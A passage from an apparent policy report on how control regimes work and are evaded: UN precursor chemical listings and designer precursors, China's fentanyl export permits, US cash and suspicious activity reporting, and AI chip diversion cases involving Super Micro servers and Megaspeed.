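| 20 July 2025 | China's domestic controls take effect |

At least 11 months passed between the US seizures and international control, and traffickers may have been using the chemical before 2023. Much of the delay came after the Commission voted. A listing takes effect 180 days after the UN Secretary-General notifies governments, and in this case the notice came about 11 weeks after the vote. China took another seven and a half months to apply the listing at home, judging by the date in CIRS Group's *Six departments impose emergency controls on two precursor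 chemicals effective July 20*.

Other fentanyl precursors followed a similar course. The convention has covered two of them, NPP and ANPP, since October 2017. In March 2022 the Commission voted to add three more, and the controls took effect that November. Argentina added those three to its national list a year later, and China did so in 2024.

### Switching to an unlisted chemical

The main way around the convention is to replace a listed chemical with a closely related unlisted one. INCB calls chemicals made for this purpose "designer precursors", and they usually have no legitimate use.

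Much of the evidence on substitution comes from a separate INCB platform, the Precursors Incident Communication System (PICS). Police, customs officers and regulators use PICS to tell each other about seizures, suspicious shipments and illegal laboratories, whereas PEN Online deals with planned lawful trade. If two countries find the same company behind separate seizures, investigators can connect the cases and work back towards the supplier.

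By November 2024, PICS had more than 700 active users in 130 countries and territories. In the preceding year they reported over 500 new incidents involving 147 substances, only 18 of which were under international control. This counts substances, not quantities, but it suggests that a system limited to the two tables would miss most of the substances producers are trying.

PICS also depends on what governments choose to share. In the first ten months of 2024, only one seizure of a fentanyl precursor, from the Netherlands, appeared on the platform. INCB contrasted this with the "abundant media coverage" of smuggling and complained particularly about reporting in North America outside the United States.

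Governments reported that in 2023 they seized over 15 tons of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, the traditional precursors of methamphetamine. They also seized almost 56 tons of one family of designer precursors for amphetamines and almost 45 tons of another for MDMA, or ecstasy. Seizures of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine had fallen over the previous decade while methamphetamine seizures stayed high, and INCB thinks the use of substitute chemicals only partly explains this.

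The Commission has responded by listing related chemicals together. It added ten chemicals between 2014 and 2022, and 18 in March 2024 alone: two fentanyl precursors and 16 designer precursors from the two families that governments had been seizing by the ton. The 16 were P-2-P methyl glycidic acid and eight of its esters, and seven esters of 3,4-MDP-2-P methyl glycidic acid. None has a known legitimate use or is regularly traded, so controlling them places very little burden on honest companies.

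But the UN list still names each ester, so a producer could look for one that isn't listed. China's law covers all esters of both acids. Canada's law covers the derivatives and analogues of 4-piperidone, the other fentanyl precursor that the Commission listed in 2024. Covering whole groups leaves fewer gaps, though exporters and customs officers may have to work out whether an unfamiliar substance belongs to one.

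The gap in the fentanyl listing is real. In 2023 US authorities seized 6 kg of another 4-piperidone derivative designed to get round controls. The seizure came at least 11 months before 4-piperidone itself came under international control, so producers were presumably already responding to national laws.

Group listing is less suitable for chemicals that factories use in bulk. For these, INCB opened PEN Online Light in October 2022 to let governments voluntarily send notices about unlisted chemicals. By November 2024, 15 exporting governments had sent almost 1,700 notices, and importing governments had objected to about 13% of them. Many concerned GBL, an industrial chemical that is also a precursor of the drug GHB. China separately reported stopping 39 GBL shipments in 2022, totalling almost 510,000 litres.

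Governments can also act without waiting for the UN. The European Union's drugs agency (EUDA, 2026) assessed nine precursors in 2025, and EU-wide controls on them began on 18 September 2026. About 50 countries control at least one chemical that the convention does not. These extra controls protect those countries but give traffickers a reason to buy where the rules are looser.

### Trade that the notices miss

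INCB relies on governments to report problems, and many don't. Only 81 of the convention's 191 state parties sent their annual form for 2023 by the deadline. Four months later, 115 governments had reported, but only 33 had explained how traffickers obtained or used the chemicals. Twenty-six states had sent nothing for at least ten years. Thirteen countries had not told INCB which authority, if any, was responsible for precursors.

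Even a perfect notice system would not cover sales within a country. Most known diversion of acetic anhydride, a heroin precursor, is from domestic trade. In August 2024, thieves in the Netherlands stole a tank container holding 27,000 litres of it, more than the 23,695 litres that governments worldwide reported seizing in 2023. Authorities later recovered 15,000 litres.

The European Union's single market creates a similar gap, because sales between member states don't count as international trade. In 2024, INCB noticed a suspicious notice from France for 500 kg of ephedrine and 500 kg of pseudoephedrine going to Libya. After meetings with the countries concerned, INCB concluded that someone had diverted the shipment inside the EU. The notice helped expose the false destination, but Libya could not have prevented the diversion by objecting, because traffickers took the chemicals before the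 shipment left Europe.

A licensed company can also supply traffickers. Romania's estimate of its legitimate need for raw ephedrine rose from one ton in 2021 to over eight tons in 2022. A Romanian company was supplying medicines to a criminal group that made at least 4.7 tons of methamphetamine. After police broke up the group in 2023, Romania cut its estimate to zero. INCB thinks the company's orders may explain the earlier increase. If so, an exporting country that checked an order against the estimate would have been relying partly on a figure that the traffickers' supplier had inflated.

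A manufacturer in India produced 3.96 million capsules for South Sudan, each of which should have contained 120 mg of pseudoephedrine. Laboratory tests found none in the samples, a shortfall that counting the capsules would not have revealed. Police arrested the company's director on charges of diverting 475 kg of the chemical, almost exactly the amount the capsules should have contained.

Some sellers never enter the system. In the year to November 2024, governments exchanged 17 notices about ANPP, covering a total of two grams. In 2023 they seized more than 580 kg of it. INCB suspects unregistered traders or a grey market with little official oversight. Almost nobody trades ANPP lawfully, and for a chemical like this, officials can learn very little about the illegal supply from the notices.

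### Chinese permits and American pressure

Chinese officials acknowledge that traffickers have diverted unlisted precursors to illegal drug makers in North America, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close counter-narcotics communication, cooperation* (2026). The convention does not require China to control exports of these chemicals, so restrictions on them depend mostly on China's willingness to cooperate with the United States.

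In November 2025, China added 13 fentanyl precursors to an export control list that applies to certain destinations, and made the United States, Mexico and Canada three of those destinations. Geopolitechs' *China export controlled more fentanyl precursor to enforce the Kuala Lumpur Deal* links the change to a trade agreement under which China also suspended export controls on gallium, germanium and other materials going to the United States.

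China added three more chemicals in May 2026. In September it added another two, as ABC News' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported. Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026) reported that this brought the total to 18, days before Xi Jinping was due at the White House.

The two governments have also worked together on individual cases. In May 2026, US officials gave China information about two suspects, which Chinese police linked to their own investigation. The police arrested 21 people in August and seized unlisted precursors of synthetic cannabinoids, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). US authorities had already arrested two Americans who allegedly bought such chemicals to make drugs for prison inmates.

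Other cases take longer. That same month, a court in Wuhan sentenced a father and son to prison terms of six years and five and a half years for organising the illegal sale of 123 batches of controlled substances. The DEA had alerted China to the case in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026).

Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in presenting the cooperation as a success. But the arrests and new permit rules are concrete steps, and the permits cover chemicals that the UN has not yet listed. The effect of these steps on supply is unknown. In February 2026, INCB reported that synthetic drug overdoses had fallen by 27% in the United States and 17% in Canada, but warned that it was too early to call this a sustained trend. China's permit rules came too late to explain much of the decline.

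The timing suggests that Beijing treats the controls partly as leverage. If relations worsened, it could stop requiring permits for unlisted chemicals without breaking the convention, though it would still have to control the listed ones.

The permits also apply only to certain destinations. China's drug-control office, in a notice reproduced by the trade site ChemRadar, singles out the United States, Canada and Mexico as high-risk and tells exporters to make foreign customers complete their own countries' import procedures. A trafficker could order an unlisted chemical for delivery to a country not on China's list of destinations and then smuggle it to Mexico.

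## Cash transaction and suspicious activity reports

The United States tracks cash by requiring banks and other businesses to report on their own customers, whereas pre-export notifications pass between governments. The businesses file a cash transaction report on anyone who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and a suspicious activity report when a customer's behaviour suggests a crime.

Congress created the system with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, after criminals had increasingly used banks. The act did not set the reporting threshold, and the Treasury chose $10,000 in a 1972 regulation. The reports now go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that lets police forces, tax investigators and other agencies search them.

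### What a cash report contains

The threshold report is officially called the currency transaction report, or CTR. Banks and credit unions filed about 84% of them in fiscal 2023, casinos about 10%, and money services businesses, such as cheque cashers, about 4%, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). The form has 57 fields. It identifies the person who handled the cash and the person or company the money was for, with their addresses, identity numbers and accounts. Banks find some of the optional fields, such as gender and occupation, awkward to fill in.

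Since 1987, banks have had to add up related cash transactions made on the same business day. Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning, and a waiter brings $5,000 to another in the afternoon. If the bank knows that both deposits are for the restaurant, it must report $11,000. It does not add deposits to withdrawals, and the count starts again the next day.

A bank cannot know in the morning whether someone will make more cash transactions later that day. One large bank told GAO that it therefore collects the details of anyone handling $500 or more, while three others collect none below $10,000. Combining a day's transactions can also produce unwieldy reports. One bank had some that named more than 750 parties, and investigators complained that such reports mix unrelated transactions.

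Banks may exempt some customers from cash transaction reports. Exempting another bank or a government body takes no paperwork, but to exempt a listed company or an ordinary business, the bank must file a form and review the exemption every year. It must also check that an ordinary business doesn't earn more than half its revenue from excluded activities, such as selling cars or transmitting money. Large banks told GAO that they make little use of exemptions because filing the reports is quicker, cheaper and legally safer.

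Businesses outside the financial sector file their own version of the cash transaction report, Form 8300. For example, a jeweller who receives more than $10,000 in cash for a necklace must file one. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the latest annual report counts.

| Reports filed | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRs | 20.6 million | 20.9 million | 20.5 million | 21.5 million |
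| Suspicion reports | 4.3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 4.8 million |
| Form 8300 | 431,800 | 421,500 | 470,400 | 420,400 |

### How inflation lowered the threshold

The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. GAO calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023 money, which means the threshold had lost 86% of its real value by 2023. The rule originally covered only very large cash transactions, but it now also covers ordinary business deposits such as a busy restaurant's weekend takings.

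Annual CTR filings rose by 62% between fiscal 2002 and 2023. Inflation was probably one cause, but banks also installed software better than human tellers at spotting related transactions. GAO estimated that a $20,000 threshold would have cut the number of CTRs in 2023 by 65%, and an inflation-adjusted threshold by at least 90%.

The national threshold was still $10,000 in late 2026. America's Credit Unions (2025) backed a bill in Congress to raise it to $30,000 and adjust it regularly for inflation, and the American Bankers Association has also asked for at least $30,000. In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise the threshold. She said the Treasury might raise it, but the Treasury had left the change out of a related rule proposal (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

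Along the Mexican border, FinCEN has moved in the opposite direction. In March 2025 it ordered certain money services businesses there to report cash transactions above $200, then raised the threshold to $1,000 in September, according to Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025). The current order covers parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico and runs until 1 March 2027, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026). Some businesses have challenged these orders in court, and FinCEN exempts any that hold an injunction.

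FinCEN has been less willing to apply low thresholds nationwide. In November 2026 it dropped plans to lower the recordkeeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*.

### Reports that nobody opens

Businesses filed about 167 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) from fiscal 2014 through 2023. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had opened only 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal by the end of that period. Several agencies also copy the data into their own systems. Counting both the portal and those systems, GAO found that agencies opened fewer than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023.

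These percentages are rough. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, and the portal counts them all as opened. An investigator can also get what they need from the summary of search results without opening a report, and the portal doesn't count that. But two agencies that use CTRs heavily told GAO that their investigators would normally open a relevant report, so the true share is probably small.

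FinCEN estimated in 2020 that a CTR takes about eight minutes to file, which GAO converted to $3.40. A few banks and credit unions found this reasonable, but others put the cost at $10 to $81, because FinCEN had left out the staff who review each report. The CTRs filed in fiscal 2025 would have cost businesses about $73 million at $3.40 each, or $215 million at $10 each. At $10, each report that an agency eventually opened would have cost about $185 ($10 ÷ 0.054).

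Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce this cost, but the size of a transaction only weakly predicts whether investigators will open the report. In 2023, agencies opened about 3.4% of the CTRs for more than $50,000 and 2.2% of the smaller ones. The type of business that filed the report was a better predictor. Agencies opened nearly 10% of recent CTRs from money services businesses, compared with under 3% of those from banks and credit unions. Reports involving restaurants, food shops and petrol stations were among the least used.

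GAO recommended that FinCEN remove fields that investigators seldom use, simplify the rules for adding up transactions, set goals for how useful CTRs should be, and reduce the number that go unused. To reduce that number, FinCEN could study which reports agencies rarely open, then raise the threshold or exempt more customers. FinCEN agreed to all four recommendations. Congress had already told the Treasury to review the form and the threshold by January 2022, but the reviews were still unfinished in mid-2024.

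Most investigators who use the reports want to keep the threshold where it is. In GAO's survey, an estimated 76% of agencies said a higher threshold would harm their work, and 52% said a lower one would help. But agencies don't pay for the filings, so they have little reason to prefer fewer of them.

### Splitting deposits as a crime

In 1986 Congress made structuring cash transactions to avoid a CTR a crime, even if the money itself is lawful.

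Waldemar Ratzlaf, the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno, Nevada, in October 1988. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report, and it lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. Ratzlaf bought cheques for less than $10,000, each from a different bank, and a jury convicted him of structuring.

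The Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four. Ratzlaf knew that banks had to report large cash transactions, and he meant to avoid the reports. But the statute punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the majority held that this required the government to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who wrote the opinion, gave the example of a small business owner who fears a tax audit and takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of making one larger deposit. On the government's reading, the owner would be a criminal even if she owed no tax and had never heard of the law.

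Congress responded by removing the word "willfully" from the structuring offence. Prosecutors must now prove that a person knew about the bank's duty to report and intended to evade it, but not that the person knew structuring was a crime, so Ginsburg's business owner would be guilty today.

The government can also seize structured money through a civil case, without convicting anyone. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined a random sample of these seizures from fiscal 2012 to 2014. TIGTA could determine where the money came from in 278 investigations, according to its report *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). In 252 of them (91%), it found no evidence of an illegal source or any other illegal use of the money. IRS investigators had identified tax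 violations in 21 of these 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

Agents had relied mainly on the pattern of deposits and usually interviewed the owners after taking the money. In 54 cases the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no sign that the agents had considered it. Only one owner in the 252 cases received a judge's decision, and she won because the government had filed its case late.

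The 91% figure does not prove that all these owners were honest. Because structuring alone justified a seizure, agents had little reason to look for another crime, and they generally did not refer the cases for a tax audit. TIGTA thought many of the deposit patterns might indicate tax avoidance. But the programme's stated purpose was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and few of these cases did that.

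TIGTA partly blamed prosecutors who encouraged "quick hit" seizures, which they could settle quickly before moving on to other cases. Money may also have been an incentive, since agencies that help in a case can ask for up to 80% of the proceeds. By September 2015, other agencies were due $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited from structuring seizures made since fiscal 2012.

In October 2014 the IRS stopped pursuing structured money from legal sources except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 the next year. The IRS later wrote to about 1,861 owners that they could ask for their money back.

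Structuring is still a useful warning sign for investigators. Officials told GAO that criminals know about the $10,000 rule and change their behaviour to avoid it, and that this often makes them easier to notice. Between fiscal 2019 and 2023, banks reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year through suspicious activity reports, which were introduced partly because customers could easily stay below a fixed threshold.

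### When a bank should be suspicious

Congress authorised suspicion reports in 1992, and banks began filing them in 1996. The official name is the suspicious activity report, or SAR.

Suppose the owner of a nail salon deposits $9,400 three days in a row. The bank's software may flag the pattern, or a cashier may mention it to a manager. A compliance officer then looks at the account. The officer can close the matter if there is a good explanation, such as a newly opened second branch. If the explanation doesn't fit the business, the officer files a report describing what happened, without telling the customer. FinCEN once estimated that this takes between half an hour and three hours.

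To make such a judgement, the bank has to know who its customers are and what they normally do. It must therefore verify their identities, monitor their accounts and train its staff. Some proposals would require companies that rent out AI chips to make similar checks on their customers.

The law leaves "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that criminals cannot learn a rule and stay just inside it. This also leaves banks unsure what they must report. A bank can face a large fine for missing a money launderer but none for reporting an honest customer, so it is safer to file when in doubt. Regulators call the result defensive filing. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to avoid trouble, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

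### How high fines can make reports useless

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models this complaint mathematically. Each transfer is either legal or money laundering, and the bank gets an imperfect signal of which it is. The bank can report the transfer but cannot tell the government how strong its suspicion is. Officials then decide how hard to investigate, and they fine the bank if they uncover laundering it failed to report.

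An example using the model's formulas and invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. A bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering. Its signal is right 90% of the time, so it flags 90 of the laundering transfers and, by mistake, 90 of the 900 legal ones. If the bank reports only the transfers it has flagged, officials receive 180 reports, half of them about laundering. Of the 820 unreported transfers, 10 (1.2%) are laundering.

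In the model, officials investigate harder when laundering is more likely. If their chance of uncovering the truth about a transfer is 1.6 times the probability that it is laundering, they have an 80% chance with each reported transfer and about a 2% chance with each unreported one.

| | Bank reports only flagged transfers | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 180 | 1,000 |
| Share of reports about laundering | 50% | 10% |
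| Chance of uncovering the truth about a reported transfer | 80% | 16% |
| Transfers that officials get to the bottom of | 160 | 160 |
| Laundering transfers uncovered | 72 | 16 |

Officials resolve the same number of transfers in both cases, but they uncover less than a quarter as much laundering when the bank reports everything. They would do no worse with no reports, since they already knew that 10% of transfers were laundering.

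The size of the fine determines which case occurs. The chance that a transfer the bank hasn't flagged is laundering and that officials will uncover it is 1.2% × 2%, or about 1 in 4,200. If a report costs the bank $50, not reporting is cheaper as long as the fine is below about $210,000 (50 × 4,200). Above that, the bank does better to report every transfer, even those that look innocent.

The fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $5 a transfer and the fine is below about $8,000, checking and reporting would cost the bank more than it saved in fines. The useful range is therefore $8,000 to $210,000, and a legislator who thinks tougher penalties always produce better information could easily set the fine too high.

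Takáts proposed lower fines, temporary protection from fines for banks with a good reporting record, and a fee for each report to make banks more selective. In the example, an extra $50 per report would raise the upper limit from $210,000 to $420,000. He also concluded that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because officials would then investigate harder, which would itself give banks more reason to report.

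His evidence from the United States fits the theory but does not prove it. Fines and reports rose steeply after the late 1990s, while money laundering prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999. Estimates of the amount of laundering were fairly stable. But prosecutors may have turned to other crimes, and a national trend is not enough to distinguish that explanation from defensive filing.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea more directly by comparing Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up, but the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The pressure seems to have produced useful information as well as noise. These banks may still have been below the point at which more pressure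 backfires.

The model also assumes that officials use reports to choose whom to investigate. If a detective already has a suspect and searches for that person's name, even many reports about other people do little harm. Defensive filing should therefore harm the search for new suspects more than it harms existing cases.

### TD Bank

Too little monitoring can be as serious a problem as too much reporting. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain a proper anti-laundering programme. According to IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. It deliberately excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through one major payment network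 from automatic monitoring. Executives had insisted that the budget should not grow from year to year, even as profits and risks increased.

Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. One of them put over $470 million through accounts in other people's names, mostly by depositing large amounts of cash. It gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep processing the deposits. Staff noticed the activity, and in one scheme a manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL" (Fortune, 2024).

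The deposits were well above $10,000, and the bank filed CTRs, but employees left out the name of the person who had brought the cash. Anyone counting reports would have thought the bank was complying. As with a gun sale to a straw buyer, the paperwork lacked the name that investigators needed.

TD Bank's penalties totaled $3.1 billion across several agencies. Banks had long been liable for heavy fines, but a penalty that may come a decade later is easier to ignore than this year's budget. Regulators and the bank's own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring, so the authorities knew of the weaknesses long before the bank pleaded guilty. Earlier, smaller penalties might have done more good than one record fine.

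The system also depends heavily on a few companies. The ten biggest filers sent about 45% of all suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. If one of them cuts back its monitoring, officials lose a large share of their information and may not notice for years.

### What investigators do with old reports

Investigators argue that a report can be useful even if nobody has opened it yet. They use the CTR archive somewhat like a telephone directory, looking up only the few entries they need. A woman who deposited $12,000 in cash in 2018 might not come under suspicion until 2026. Her CTR could then lead detectives to an account they didn't know about, or to the person who carried the cash for her, whose name may not be in the bank's other records.

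GAO's figures partly support this argument. Agencies opened 5.7% of CTRs within three years of filing, 6.6% within five and 7.6% within nine, although the longer periods cover fewer years' filings. If this pattern is typical, about a quarter of the CTRs that agencies open within nine years are more than three years old when first opened. Deleting the reports after three years would lose some useful ones, but more than nine in ten reports would go unopened even if FinCEN kept them for nine years.

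Agencies searched the data 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025, nearly always through their own systems. The searches covered CTRs, suspicion reports and other filings. The FBI arrested 5,957 people that year who had links to reports. Of its active investigations under a programme against organised crime and drugs, 47.6% had links to CTRs or suspicion reports.

A link between a report and a case doesn't show that the report helped the investigation. The IRS's criminal investigators found that the main subject appeared in a CTR in 66.8% of the cases they opened in fiscal 2025. But many of the people they investigate run businesses that handle a lot of cash, and CTRs named nearly 11 million business customers in fiscal 2023. The 66.8% is hard to interpret without knowing how often CTRs name similar businesses that nobody investigated.

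The share of cases that began with a filing is a more informative measure. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the IRS's new criminal investigations began with one of these filings. Suspicion reports accounted for 89.3% of those investigations and CTRs for 9.2%, although businesses file more than four times as many CTRs. Per report filed, suspicion reports therefore started roughly 40 times as many investigations as CTRs. The true ratio may differ because some cases begin with reports from earlier years, but the gap is large.

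GAO also asked agencies what they would have done without CTRs. An estimated 64% said suspicious activity reports would have let them work about as efficiently, and 51% said the same of bank records. The remaining agencies would have worked more slowly or could not have used those sources. An investigator has to know which bank to ask before requesting its records, and agencies said account details were the most valuable information in a CTR.

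The IRS opposes a higher threshold, citing its own figures. It says half the cash amounts in the CTRs from its investigations were below about $12,500. Nearly half of the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with a CTR for less than $20,000, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*.

These figures show that a $20,000 threshold would remove records that investigators now have. About 65% of all CTRs are for $20,000 or less, so the figures don't show that small transactions are especially revealing. The IRS also hasn't said how many of these subjects appeared in larger CTRs or in suspicious activity reports, which investigators would still have under the higher threshold.

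### A register of company owners, opened and then closed

A report that names a company is of limited use if nobody knows who controls the company. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, was meant to fix this with a registry. It required millions of companies to tell FinCEN who ultimately owned or controlled them (their "beneficial owners").

The public could not search the registry. According to GAO, a December 2023 rule opened it to authorised users, such as law enforcement and national security agencies, that had procedures to protect the data, and FinCEN began the first phase of access in spring 2024. Officials and experts told GAO that criminals could get around the law by setting up types of entity that did not have to report.

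In March 2025 FinCEN made the gap far larger by exempting all companies formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they could leave out any American owners. On 11 August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* presents the change as relief for millions of small business owners and says FinCEN will delete the information Americans have already filed.

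The exemption also undermines what remains of the registry, because someone who wants to hide behind a company can form one in the United States instead of abroad, and FinCEN will have no record of the owner. A bank may still ask who owns the company when it opens an account, but only the bank will have that information unless an investigator knows to ask for it.

FinCEN dropped domestic companies from the registry about a year after it began giving agencies access, so there is little evidence of how useful a complete registry would have been. Several state attorneys general have sued to overturn the rule and asked the court to stop FinCEN from deleting the data while the case continues. It is unclear whether the deletion has begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. If the states win after the data is deleted, companies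 may have to file it again, as Quebec's gun owners did.

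## How restricted AI chips are diverted and what officials can see

Smugglers usually buy AI chips through a company whose owners or real customers are hard to identify. BIS has no registry of the chips, so investigators have to reconstruct each route from records that businesses and foreign governments hold.

### From the designer to the data centre

A designer such as Nvidia pays a chip factory, or foundry, to make the chips, usually in Taiwan. A server maker puts several chips in each server and sells the servers, often through middlemen.

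| Who has the chip | What they normally record | When BIS is likely to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Its direct customers, and some of their customers | When investigators ask |
| Foundry | Chips produced | Rarely, since the factory is abroad |
| Server maker | Chips bought, servers built and who ordered them | In export filings if the server leaves the United States, otherwise on request |
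| Distributor or reseller | The next buyer | When a sale needs a licence or report, or a foreign government helps |
| Data centre | Equipment installed and customers served | During an inspection |

BIS also uses intelligence, tips from industry and companies' reports of their own violations, as Feldgoise told Tavenner.

US officials see least when goods move between two foreign countries. Until November 2026, a server could go from Taiwan to a Malaysian buyer without a US licence, and US officials might learn of it only from Malaysian customs data. BIS now requires a licence or a report for such sales, but it still relies on the seller to name the right end user. Individual chips are also much harder to trace once they are inside complete servers, according to Tom's Hardware.

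Foreign officials can also lose track of shipments. In March 2025, Singapore was investigating possible fraud in shipments of servers to Malaysia. A Singaporean minister said officials did not know for certain whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia or gone elsewhere, Fortune (2025) reported. Singapore had to ask Malaysia and the United States for more information.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

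The largest prosecution so far concerns servers from Super Micro, a US manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the allegations.

Prosecutors say the defendants told executives of a South-east Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to the buyer through Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

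The manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, so the defendants allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto replicas and their boxes.

A count of the boxes would have matched the paperwork. To detect the substitution, an inspector would have had to open a server, and preferably switch it on and read the serial numbers electronically. According to the indictment, quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the buyer "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers. Anyone who had compared its orders with its data centre space and electricity supply would have had a reason to ask questions, even without visiting the warehouse.

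On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added Sam Shao, a Chinese citizen, to the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he used his companies as a front for orders placed for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The department also said that one of his companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Liaw is awaiting trial and Chang and Shao are fugitives, so no jury has yet heard the evidence.

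### Megaspeed

Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to press reports that Kondi cites. Thairath Online reports that the company began as part of a Chinese gaming company and imported about 136,000 chips, citing Malaysian and Indonesian customs data for the total. More than half were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

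Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, according to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI. That leaves roughly 50,000 unaccounted for. Some chips could have been in storage or in transit, or Megaspeed could have resold them lawfully, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. Epoch AI's estimates of how many of the 50,000 went to China range from none to all of them.

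The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) confirms some of the timeline. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

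So investigators had suspicions for at least four months, and perhaps more than a year, before they asked the chip designer what it had sold. Nvidia says it never received a formal warning. BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it, or send a seller an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular customer. Nvidia told the Financial Times that BIS had done neither for Megaspeed when Nvidia stopped selling (quoted in Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to know why the administration kept its concerns from Nvidia. Secrecy can protect an investigation, but the seller may continue to supply the suspect while it lasts.

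The December indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). The indictment charges three people but not Megaspeed, and it doesn't accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part.

On 3 December, five days before that indictment became public, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He said, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He promised to cooperate with the government's inquiries and said Nvidia had created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls.

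Two days earlier, Huang had told a House inquiry more firmly that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that the later version describes only what Huang believed, so it could be true even if Megaspeed had diverted chips. Meeks said that by the end of the House interview, Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China.

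The committee's Republican majority said that Huang didn't know or couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks it had made. Huang has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), whom some US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He says he never gave her confidential information and did not think she was a spy. Even if that is true, the case shows the weakness of relying on a seller to report suspicions about a large customer.

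### A guilty plea and some smaller cases

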